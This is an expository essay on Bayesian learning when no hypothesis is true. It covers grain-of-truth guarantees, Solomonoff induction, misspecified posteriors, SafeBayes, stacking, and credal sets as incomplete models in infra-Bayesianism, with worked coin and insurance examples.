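# Credal Sets and Averaging over Hypotheses When No Hypothesis Is True

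## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that if two distributions belong to it, so does every weighted average of them. Statisticians, economists and some AI alignment researchers use credal sets to describe an agent that can determine some features of its environment and has no probabilities for the rest. Credal sets are one answer to a problem in Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a collection of hypotheses, and the main guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but often none of them is.

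### The Bayesian agent

An agent watches someone toss a coin repeatedly. Before each toss, the agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins one unit and a wrong one loses one. The agent's *environment* is whatever produces its observations. Here that is the coin and the person tossing it, but in general an environment may also respond to the agent's actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, such as "bet on the side that has come up more often, and stay out if they are tied".

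The agent does not know the environment. It has a *hypothesis class*, the set of hypotheses it can consider, and a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any observations. Suppose there are two hypotheses, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, each with weight 1/2. The *mixture* is the weighted average of the two distributions, which is also a distribution and gives heads a probability of 0.65. If heads comes up, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of heads under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add to one. The new weights, called the *posterior*, are 5/13 for the fair coin and 8/13 for the biased one, which raises the forecast for heads to about 0.685.

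*Expected utility* is the average payoff under the agent's current distribution, so a bet on heads now has an expected utility of 0.685 − 0.315 = 0.37 units. A Bayesian agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. *Regret* is how much less an agent obtains than a stated benchmark. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, someone who knew this would bet on heads every time and expect 0.6 units per toss. An agent that does not bet on the first ten tosses has an expected regret of 6 units against that benchmark.

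### What the guarantees promise when one hypothesis is true

A learning problem is *realizable* when the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the class, and *non-realizable* when it is not. A prior over a countable class has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment a positive weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes this condition as an inequality. If P is the true distribution and Q is the agent's mixture, there must be a constant c > 0 such that Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every finite sequence of observations x. The prior weight of P can serve as c, because P times its weight is one of the terms summed in the mixture.

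This inequality limits how badly the agent can do compared with P. Suppose the agent's score for each toss is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up, so certainty in the right side scores 0 and a forecast of 1/2 scores −1. Over a whole sequence x, the agent's total is log Q(x), and a forecaster using P would total log P(x). Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* that the inequality therefore keeps the agent's regret against P, log P(x) − log Q(x), to at most log(1/c) on any sequence of any length. With a prior weight of 1/1000, the regret is at most about ten units in total, however many tosses there are.

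In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem with a stronger conclusion. It requires *absolute continuity*, which means that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. A grain of truth is enough for this. The theorem states that, with probability one under P, the *total variation distance* between the agent's forecasts and the true conditional probabilities goes to zero as observations accumulate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines this distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Such events include not only the next toss but also claims about the entire infinite future, such as "heads will come up at least once in every hundred tosses from now on". *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) contains a proof that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this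 kind of convergence.

The guarantee covers only what the agent's policy lets it observe. If the tosser also has a second coin and tosses it only on request, an agent that never asks can forecast the first coin perfectly and be wrong about the second forever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this can be harmful where one wrong action may mean a permanent loss. A Bayesian agent with a grain of truth may avoid the action that would have corrected its prior, and so never learn to act optimally.

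The theorem also does not establish whether its condition holds. According to *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), the result on a Bayesian reading concerns only what a forecaster believes will happen. An agent whose hypothesis class omits the true environment is just as sure in advance that its forecasts will become accurate as an agent whose class includes it.

### Three coins under Laplace's rule

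Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Appel in which hypotheses are credal sets or generalizations of them. The essay tests one Bayesian forecaster on three different coins. The forecaster assumes that the tosses are independent, that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias θ, and that all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n tosses with h heads, the posterior density of θ is proportional to θ^h·(1 − θ)^(n−h). The forecast for heads is the mean of θ under this density, (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

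If the coin does have a fixed bias, the share of heads converges to it, and so does the forecast. Gelb counts this prior as correctly specified. That is right in the sense that the class contains every bias, so the problem is realizable, but a uniform prior over a continuum gives each single bias a weight of zero. If the bias is 0.7, for example, the long-run share of heads is certain to be exactly 0.7, yet the forecaster gives that event probability zero after any number of tosses. So absolute continuity fails, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply. Forecasts for any fixed number of coming tosses still become accurate, as Leike's thesis explains, but this is a weaker kind of convergence than the theorem would give. No single forecaster can achieve the stronger kind for every bias.

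Now suppose the coin alternates, landing tails on odd tosses and heads on even ones. No fixed bias describes this coin. The forecast settles at 1/2, which Gelb regards as a reasonable approximation and the best one in the class. How reasonable it is depends on its use. It gives exactly the right number of heads in the next thousand tosses but is useless for betting on single tosses. Before each odd toss, heads and tails have come up equally often, so the forecast is exactly 1/2. Before each even toss, tails has come up once more than heads, so the forecast for heads is slightly below 1/2, but the coin lands heads. An agent that bets on the likelier side, and on heads when the two are equally likely, therefore loses every bet.

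Gelb's third coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each block twice as long as the last. Suppose a block of length L has just ended, where L is large. The earlier blocks contain 1 + 2 + … + L/2 = L − 1 tosses between them, so there have been about 2L tosses in all. The side that filled the last block also filled every second block before it, and so it has come up about L + L/4 + L/16 + … = 4L/3 times. Its share is (4L/3)/(2L) = 2/3. The limit is already visible after a few blocks:

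| Block just ended | Tosses so far | Times this side has come up | Forecast that it comes up next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.647 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 |

So at the end of each block the forecaster gives about 2/3 to the side that will not appear at all in the next one. That side's lead of 2L/3 tosses takes the first third of the new block to wear off, and each such spell of error is twice as long as the one before. The forecast swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever and no bias in the class is a good approximation. (Oddly, the agent that bets on the likelier side does better here than against the alternating coin, since it is right for about two thirds of each block. How bad a wrong model is depends on the use one makes of it.)

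### Why a larger class is no general cure

Adding "the coin alternates" and "the blocks double in length" to the class, with any positive weight on each, restores the guarantees for those two coins. Adding more hypotheses in this way can cover many other environments, but not all of them.

According to the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, every learning method needs restrictive assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. (Sterkenburg adds that the precise statements depend on how one defines the problem and success, and that weak enough definitions do permit a free lunch.) For any forecaster, we can construct a bad sequence of coin tosses by having the coin always land on a side to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2. The forecaster never does better than guessing, while someone who knows how the sequence is constructed can predict every toss.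 For Laplace's rule, with ties going to tails, this construction produces the alternating coin.

The most ambitious proposal admits every distribution that a computer program can calculate. There are only countably many programs, so each distribution can have a positive weight, and the resulting mixture has a grain of truth for every computable environment. Ray Solomonoff proposed a version in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the class on the grounds that it includes essentially any conceivable natural environment.

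Even if nature is computable, which is hard to judge, the agent still needs a forecaster it can run. The contrary coin is a problem here too, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why. If the forecaster is a program, the coin that contradicts it is also a program, so there is a computable sequence that the forecaster never learns. Therefore, no program can compute the mixture over all computable distributions. Approximating the mixture does not help. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation behaves like Solomonoff's forecasters in the long run.

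### Can an agent model a world that contains it?

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's screen name) and Vanessa Kosoy, argues more directly that a real agent's class of hypotheses will not contain the true environment. An agent cannot use a hypothesis that takes more computation to evaluate than the agent has. The real world contains the agent and can contain other, more complex agents. So the world is harder to compute than the agent is, and no hypothesis that the agent can use describes it exactly. Solomonoff's mixture has the same problem, because running it requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and none of the mixture's hypotheses contains such a device. Gelb calls the limitation irreflexivity and quotes a podcast interview in which Kosoy said that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief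 that the world has low computational complexity".

The argument fails when people put it in terms of size, as they often do, because a program can contain a complete description of itself. In that version, a model of the world has to include the agent, whose model includes the world, and so on without end, so nothing can contain a complete model of itself. But programs can describe themselves by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates: for any computable rule f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns a program x into "print the text of x", then e prints its own text.

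A world with regular laws may have a short description, so an agent does not have to store it item by item. No method can compress every string, since there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, but the agent only has to compress the world it lives in.

The part of the size argument that survives is Legg's (2006) result, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, that no forecaster can learn all sequences up to a complexity well above its own. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a forecaster by the length of the shortest program for it. A very simple forecaster can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts tails will learn any sequence that ends in unbroken tails, however complex its beginning. The proof of the limit uses the contrary coin. A program for this coin consists of the forecaster plus a short instruction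 to show the opposite side, so the coin is hardly more complex than the forecaster. The forecaster cannot learn its contrary coin, so if it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the coin must have complexity above n, and the forecaster's own complexity must be at least about n. Legg notes that the proof also applies to computing time, because reversing a prediction takes almost none.

Other agents can unintentionally produce an effect similar to that of contrary coins. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose each player thinks that the other cooperates until some round t, or until it meets a defection, and always defects after that.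 The best response to any prior over these policies is also one of these policies, so two such players can have a grain of truth about each other. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class, and each player faces a policy it never considered.

Leike and colleagues also found a solution that uses a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when the program can consult the oracle itself. Suppose a program uses the oracle to find which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, then produces the other one. The oracle answers at random, with equal probability, so both outputs are equally likely. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to build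 a class that contains all computable strategies and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting each hypothesis describe a whole universe with the agent inside it.

So an agent can, without contradiction, consider a world that contains the agent itself. But no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can only produce a series of answers that converge to the right ones, and because it can't tell how close it has come, this is of little use to an agent that has to act by a deadline.

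A commenter on Gelb's essay questions a different step, the assumption that an agent must be able to evaluate a hypothesis to learn that it is true. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points and lines. The number is either always the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or always the size of the largest group with no two joined. As far as anyone knows, both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But an agent can identify the rule with one query, by asking for the number assigned to a network of n points in which every pair is joined. The answer is n under the first rule and 1 under the second.

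The example shows that the amount of computation needed to evaluate a single hypothesis is a poor guide to how hard the class is to learn. It also shows that a learner can write down a hypothesis without being able to use it. The learner in the example now knows the rule but still cannot compute the number for a large new network, and an agent whose payoff depended on that number would need to compute it.

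In a reply in the comments, Kosoy accepts the point but calls it mostly immaterial. She argues that it would rescue realizability only if there were a class of hypotheses that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. The class has to be very broad, because people build learning algorithms when they do not know most of what the agent needs to know or cannot write it all in by hand. She finds it extremely implausible that such a class could meet all three demands. This is weaker than the claim she makes with Diffractor that the real world is necessarily non-realizable, though it is hard to think of a counterexample outside toy problems. Because of non-realizability, the two aim for something more modest than learning the environment. They want an agent to do well whenever its environment has some easily computed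 property, such as "every other toss is tails", even if nothing the agent can compute describes the tosses in between.

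## What Bayesian averaging does when every hypothesis is false

An agent can still apply Bayes' rule when its hypothesis class omits the true environment. It can weight its hypotheses, average their forecasts and choose by expected utility, and part of the guarantee from the realizable case still holds. In most cases the posterior also converges on the hypothesis nearest the truth, but nearness is defined by a measure of forecasting error that does not depend on what the agent will use the forecast for.

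### A bound that needs no true hypothesis

A forecaster's *log loss* on an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. This is the logarithmic score from the coin examples with its sign reversed, measured in *nats* (natural-log units) instead of base-2 units. A forecast of 1/2 has a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

The argument that limits the mixture's regret against a true hypothesis works just as well for a false one. The probability Q(x) that the mixture gives to a sequence x is a sum that includes wₖHₖ(x), where wₖ is the prior weight of hypothesis Hₖ, so Q(x) ≥ wₖHₖ(x). Taking logarithms and reversing the signs turns this into a bound on total log loss:

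−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln Hₖ(x) + ln(1/wₖ).

On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis k by at most ln(1/wₖ), where wₖ is the prior weight of hypothesis k. The proof makes no assumptions about the true distribution.

In a continuous family each hypothesis has weight zero, and the excess can grow, though slowly. For Laplace's rule it is at most ln(n + 1) after n tosses. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give (k/2)·ln n as the typical expected excess when the best hypothesis belongs to a model with k free parameters.

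This bound does not guarantee good decisions, partly because even the best hypothesis may predict badly. For the alternating coin, the best fixed bias is 1/2, which has a log loss of 0.693 nats on every toss, and the mixture can do just as badly without violating the bound.

The bound also covers only the sequence the agent sees, which depends on its actions. If two hypotheses differ only about actions the agent never takes, such as asking for the tosser's second coin, they have the same log loss and their relative weights never change. The bound still holds, even if the agent would have gained a lot by trying those actions. If actions also change the environment, the policy that suits a hypothesis might have led to a quite different sequence, which the bound doesn't cover.

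### Which false hypothesis wins

Let P be the true distribution of a single observation. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a hypothesis H from P is

D(P‖H) = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/H(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is the extra log loss per observation that a forecaster using H should expect, compared with one who knows P. It is zero only if H equals P, and infinite if H gives probability zero to something that can happen. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since D(P‖H) and D(H‖P) generally differ.

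Suppose the observations are independent draws from P. Each observation x multiplies the posterior odds of H₁ against H₂ by H₁(x)/H₂(x). By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm of this factor converges to D(P‖H₂) − D(P‖H₁). If H₁ has the smaller divergence, its odds against H₂ therefore eventually grow exponentially, however small its prior weight, as long as that weight is positive.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence among those the prior supports, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. The conditions include independent draws from a fixed distribution and restrictions on the likelihoods and the parameter space. Shalizi (2009) notes in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified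 Models* that these restrictions are rather strong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to infinite-dimensional classes, where how fast the posterior concentrates depends on the size of the class and how much prior weight lies near the best hypotheses.

The carrier may contain several hypotheses, and Berk showed that the posterior need not converge to any one of them. In an example from Grünwald and van Ommen, the class has two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and the true coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so the odds are 4 to the power of the lead of heads over tails. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 either way is only one standard deviation, yet it gives odds of 4¹⁰⁰ to 1 for one of the hypotheses. Later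 the lead will reverse, and the agent will be just as sure of the other one. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point.

Shalizi's extension drops the assumption of independent draws. Instead, he requires that each hypothesis's difference in log loss from the true distribution, divided by the number of observations, converge to a limit, called the hypothesis's divergence rate. At least some hypotheses must have a finite rate, and the prior must not put too much weight on hypotheses for which this convergence is slow. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses goes to zero unless the set contains hypotheses with rates arbitrarily close to the lowest in the class. Whether the prior is suitable depends on the process that generates the data, so an agent cannot check the conditions by inspecting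 its prior alone.

His example is a process that produces 1s in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of 0s of any length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, for every finite k. None of them is true, because after a long run of 1s the next symbol depends on whether the run's length is odd or even, and no fixed window is always long enough to determine that. But chains with long enough windows approximate the process as closely as one likes, so the posterior shifts to ever larger k and the mixture's average excess log loss goes to zero. Non-realizability therefore does little harm here. The theorem does not cover the coin whose blocks double in length, because the share of heads never converges and neither does the average log loss of a biased coin.

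### The nearest hypothesis can be the wrong one to act on

Suppose each round has one of three outcomes, a, b or c. Outcome c costs the agent 100 units unless it has paid 1 unit for insurance beforehand. The agent has two hypotheses, both false:

| | a | b | c | Divergence from truth (nats) | Expected utility without insurance | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | −2 | insure |
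| H₁ | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.041 | −0.1 | decline |
| H₂ | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.080 | −2 | insure |

H₁ is badly wrong about c, but c is rare. The divergence of H₁ is 0.98·ln(0.49/0.4995) + 0.02·ln(20) ≈ −0.019 + 0.060 = 0.041. H₂ is exactly right about c but wrong about the common outcomes, and its divergence is 0.49·ln(0.49/0.68) + 0.49·ln(0.49/0.30) ≈ 0.080.

In a typical hundred rounds, a and b occur 49 times each and c twice. Each c divides the odds for H₁ by 20, so two divide them by 400. But each pair of one a and one b multiplies the odds by 0.4995²/(0.68 × 0.30) ≈ 1.22, and 49 such pairs multiply them by about 19,000. The odds for H₁ therefore rise by a factor of about 48. The number of c's varies a lot, and H₂ may be the more probable hypothesis for hundreds of rounds, but in the long run the odds favor H₁.

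With equal prior weights, the agent initially buys insurance, which is the right choice. The mixture gives c a probability of 0.0105, so the expected loss without insurance is 1.05, slightly more than the insurance price of 1. Once the weight of H₁ passes 10/19 ≈ 0.526, the agent stops insuring, and its long-run regret is 1 unit per round relative to always insuring. More data have made its decisions worse, even though its log loss stays within ln 2 of the better hypothesis's, as the bound requires.

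### When a mixture predicts better than all its members

In that example the posterior does find the nearest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen found that it can take a long time to do so, even when the nearest hypothesis would be very good to act on. (Statisticians call a class like this *misspecified*, which means the same as non-realizable.)

The agent predicts a number Y from up to 50 other numbers X₁, …, X₅₀. Under each hypothesis, Y is a weighted sum of the first p of these plus normally distributed noise, which has the same variance for every data point. The prior covers every p from 0 to 50. In the correct-model experiment, Y is 0.1·(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 1/40. In the wrong-model experiment, a fair coin decides the type of each data point. On heads, Y and all the X's are zero. On tails, Y follows the same formula, but the noise has variance 1/20. The average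 variance is still 1/40, so the hypotheses are wrong only in assuming that the variance is the same for every data point. The hypothesis with the right four coefficients and variance 1/40 has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution and makes the best possible predictions of Y by squared error.

Although the zeros lie exactly on the line that the agent ought to learn, over 30 runs ordinary Bayesian averaging put most of its weight on models with far too many variables. For the first hundred or so data points, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It eventually recovered, as the convergence theorems require, but took much longer with 100 available variables than with 50. In the correct-model experiment, the extra variables made no difference. The experimenters suspect that with infinitely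 many variables the agent would never recover, which their simulations suggest but do not prove. They call their setup "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

This happens because the class is not convex, meaning that a mixture of two hypotheses in it is generally not in the class. In the example of the two biased coins, if the true coin is fair, each hypothesis has an expected log loss of −½·ln 0.2 − ½·ln 0.8 ≈ 0.916 nats per toss. An equal mixture of the two gives heads the correct probability of exactly 1/2, and its expected log loss is only 0.693 nats per toss.

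The regression agent exploits the same possibility. It averages over many complicated hypotheses that have wrong coefficients and too little noise. When all the X's are zero, the coefficients don't matter, so the hypotheses agree that Y is near zero and the mixture gives the observed zero a very high probability density. The agent's predictions are inaccurate on the other half of the data, but its low log loss on the zeros more than offsets this. Any single hypothesis in the class with near-best log loss also has near-best squared error, but this isn't true of mixtures, so the agent can have an excellent log loss and still predict Y poorly.

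An agent can detect that its hypotheses are all false when the mixture predicts the data much better than the best of them, because its own prior makes such a large lead nearly impossible. If the data came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the probability that the mixture would beat that hypothesis by K nats or more is at most e^(−K). After about 90 data points, Grünwald and van Ommen's mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best hypothesis, which has a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the prior.

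### Slowing the posterior down

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a *tempered* posterior. The agent raises each likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior weight. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns anything. A rate in between makes it learn more slowly, so the prior matters for longer. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data:

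1. List some candidate rates, such as 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each data point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Find the log loss of every single hypothesis on the new data point, average these losses using the posterior weights, and add the result to a running total.
4. Choose the rate with the smallest total.

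SafeBayes improves predictions because of its third step, which takes the log loss of each hypothesis's forecast and then averages the losses. A posterior therefore scores well only if the individual hypotheses with most of its weight predict well. Ordinary Bayesian scoring averages the forecasts first and then takes the log loss of the average, which gives a mixture credit for predicting better than its members. When η was chosen by the mixture's log loss instead of by SafeBayes's averaged loss, it stayed close to 1 and the predictions did not improve.

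In the wrong-model experiment, SafeBayes usually chose an η of about 0.4. It needed roughly twice as many data points as in the correct-model experiment to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable because half the points are uninformative zeros. In the correct-model experiment it did slightly worse than ordinary averaging. Grünwald had earlier proved that a version of the algorithm finds the hypothesis nearest in KL divergence if there is a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ, but these regression models have no such limit.

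Tempering helps only if the nearest hypothesis is the one the agent needs, and in the insurance example it isn't. With any fixed tempering rate above zero, the odds for H₁ still grow without limit, so the agent still gives up its insurance, but later.

### Choosing the weights for the mixture's sake

A different repair takes advantage of the fact that a mixture can beat its members. *Stacking* chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as good as possible, without asking which hypothesis is most probable. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend it for what statisticians call the *M-open* case, where none of the candidate models is true and nobody can write down the true one. The *M-closed* case is the realizable one. (In a third case, *M-complete*, the modeller has a model that represents their actual beliefs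 but uses simpler ones for convenience.)

The procedure first fits each model separately. For each data point, it then computes the probability each model would assign to that point if fitted only to the other points. This prevents a flexible model from scoring well on a point just because it was fitted to it. The procedure then averages the models' probabilities for each point, choosing nonnegative weights that add up to one and maximize the sum of the logarithms of these averages. Finally, it uses the same weights to combine the forecasts of the models fitted to all the data.

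Yao and colleagues compare stacking with Bayesian averaging on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same variance and means 1, 2, …, 8. Bayesian averaging converges on the model with mean 3, whose divergence from the true distribution is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 nats. Stacking spreads its weight across models, and a mixture with weight 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4 has a divergence of only about 0.01. Stacking cannot reach zero because no mixture of the candidates equals the true distribution. They also added increasing numbers of copies of the model with mean 4. With equal prior weights on all entries, each copy moves Bayesian averaging further towards that model, but stacking is unaffected because the set of possible mixtures stays the same.

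Stacking's weights can be unstable in small samples, and leaving out one point at a time is a sensible test only if future data will resemble past data. Its theoretical justification is also weakest in M-open problems, where people most want to use it. According to *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016), stacking approaches the choice a Bayesian would make in M-complete problems as data accumulate, but this justification does not carry over to M-open ones.

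McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, extend the idea from a short list of models to a whole continuous family. They start from a known fact about Bayes' rule. Among all ways Q of distributing weight over the hypotheses, the posterior after n observations is the one that minimizes

(average over the data of Σ Q(H)·(−ln H(x))) + D(Q‖prior)/n.

The first term is the average of the hypotheses' losses, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. As n grows, the penalty fades. An average of losses is smallest when all the weight is on the hypothesis with the smallest loss, so the posterior concentrates on a single false hypothesis. The predictively oriented posterior replaces the first term with the loss of the average forecast, −ln Σ Q(H)·H(x). If one hypothesis is true, the weight still concentrates on it. If none is true,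 the weights generally settle on the best mixture and stay spread out, however much data arrives.

In one test by McLatchie and colleagues, each hypothesis assumes a fixed regression coefficient, while the true one switches at random between 2 and −2. No single hypothesis fits, but an equal mixture of the hypotheses with coefficients 2 and −2 is exactly right. A standard posterior using the same measure of error concentrates on one coefficient, while their new posterior recovers the mixture. They also prove, under regularity conditions, that when some mixture predicts better than every single hypothesis, their method predicts strictly better than the standard posteriors for large enough sample size n. When one of the hypotheses is true, their method's disadvantage is at most of order ln n/√n.

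Each of these weights reflects the share of the data that its hypothesis describes best, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. An agent cannot update the weights one observation at a time, because the new weights depend on all the earlier data, not just on the old weights. The posterior also has no explicit formula, which makes it hard to compute. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that standard sampling methods can handle, and applies it to spatial data, physics simulations and epidemiology.

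SafeBayes treats a mixture that predicts better than any of its members as a sign of trouble, whereas McLatchie and colleagues seek such a mixture with their predictively oriented posterior. The better approach depends on the task. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary averaging when only log loss matters, and SafeBayes for tasks such as predicting Y, where the hypothesis nearest the truth in KL divergence also performs best. For any other task, they think one must change the model or build the task's own loss function into the method.

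Insurance is one of those other tasks. Given enough data, stacking and the predictively oriented posterior would both put a weight of about 0.72 on H₁ and 0.28 on H₂. This mixture has a divergence of 0.015, much lower than that of either hypothesis alone. But it gives c a probability of only 0.0064, and insurance is worth buying only if that probability is above 0.01, so the agent still declines.

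The weights could be chosen to get the insurance decision right, since the agent insures whenever H₁ has a weight below 0.526. But suppose the agent can also bet on a at even odds. The true probability of a is 0.49, so the agent should refuse. H₂ greatly overstates this probability, and the mixture puts it below 1/2 only if H₁ has a weight above 0.997. So no mixture of the two hypotheses gets both decisions right. The agent would need to take the probability of c from H₂ and the relative probabilities of a and b from H₁, which it can't do by averaging whole distributions.

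## Hypotheses as convex sets of distributions

In the insurance example, the two facts the agent needed each describe a set of distributions, one containing all those with p(c) = 0.02 and the other all those with p(a) = p(b). The only distribution in both sets is the true one, (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). An agent that knew only that p(c) = 0.02 would still make the right decision about insurance, because declining it has an expected utility of −2 under every distribution in the first set.

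### From an interval to a set

When only two outcomes are possible, the probability of one determines the whole distribution, so a *credal set* is a closed interval of probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and the agent knows only that at most 25 are red. For a single draw, the agent's credal set is the interval from 0 to 0.25 for the probability of red.

The agent assigns no probabilities to the points in this interval, so it doesn't consider 0.10 more likely than 0.20, less likely, or equally likely. This lack of assigned probabilities is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, and economists also call it *ambiguity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins, one known to be fair and one of completely unknown bias. A Bayesian may well give heads a probability of 1/2 for both. An agent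 using credal sets gives heads the single value 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the other.

For any finite number of outcomes, a credal set is a non-empty, convex and closed set K of probability distributions. Convex means that if p and q are in K, so is αp + (1 − α)q for every α between 0 and 1. Closed means that K contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and therefore its own boundary. With three outcomes a, b and c, the possible distributions fill a triangle whose corners each make one outcome certain, and a credal set is a region of this triangle without dents or holes. The region can be a line segment, such as the distributions with p(c) = 0.02, which run from (0.98, 0, 0.02) to (0, 0.98, 0.02). An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set with one member.

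### Lower and upper expectations

Let f be any quantity that depends on the outcome, such as the payoff of a bet. Its expected value under a distribution p is E_p(f) = Σ p(x)·f(x). A credal set K gives a range of expected values, whose ends are the *lower expectation* L(f) and the *upper expectation* U(f):

L(f) = min E_p(f) and U(f) = max E_p(f), over all p in K.

The upper expectation contains no extra information, since U(f) = −L(−f).

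If the probability of red is p, a one-unit bet on black at even odds has an expected payoff of 1 − 2p. For the urn, this has a lower expectation of 0.5 and an upper expectation of 1. The same bet on red ranges from −1 to −0.5. The agent can therefore count on an expected gain of at least half a unit from betting on black, whatever the urn contains. (The *maximin rule* chooses the act with the highest lower expectation, which here is the bet on black.)

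Lower and upper expectations can also be interpreted as prices. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red. Its lower expectation, 0, is the most the agent would pay to buy it, and its upper expectation, 0.25, is the least the agent would accept to sell it. At a price of 0.10, the agent neither buys nor sells. A Bayesian who judges bets by expected value cannot refuse both sides of a bet, because their expected values sum to zero and so at least one of them is not negative.

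An interval for each event does not always determine a credal set. Suppose the agent knows only that outcome a is twice as probable as outcome b. Then p(a) can be anything from 0 to 2/3, p(b) anything from 0 to 1/3, and p(c) anything from 0 to 1. The larger set defined by p(a) ≤ 2/3 and p(b) ≤ 1/3 gives the same interval for every event. But the expected payoff of a bet that wins 1 on a and loses 2 on b is always 0 in the first set, while it ranges from −2/3 to 2/3 in the second. The theory therefore uses expectations of arbitrary payoffs, not just probabilities.

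### A true hypothesis about a world too complex to describe

Now suppose the environment produces an endless sequence of bits. Every odd-numbered bit is 0, and the agent has no idea what determines the even-numbered ones. Its hypothesis is the set

K = {p : p(bit i is 1) = 0 for every odd i}.

This set is convex because if two distributions give an event probability zero, so does any average of them. It is closed because a limit of zeros is zero. It includes a distribution that makes the even bits independent tosses of a fair coin, one that makes them the binary digits of π, and infinitely many others.

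The even bits could also be uncomputable. For example, bit 2n could be 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. The true distribution then gives probability 1 to a single uncomputable sequence, so it is missing even from Solomonoff's class of all computable distributions. It still belongs to K, which takes one line to write down. The agent defines K by a condition rather than by listing its members, so K can contain the true distribution even if the agent could never describe that distribution. The hypothesis also remains true if a contrary coin sets the even bits, because the odd bits are still 0.

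A credal set used as a hypothesis is an *incomplete model* because it specifies only a property of the environment. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the true distribution. A class of such hypotheses can therefore contain a true one even when the problem is non-realizable in the ordinary sense.

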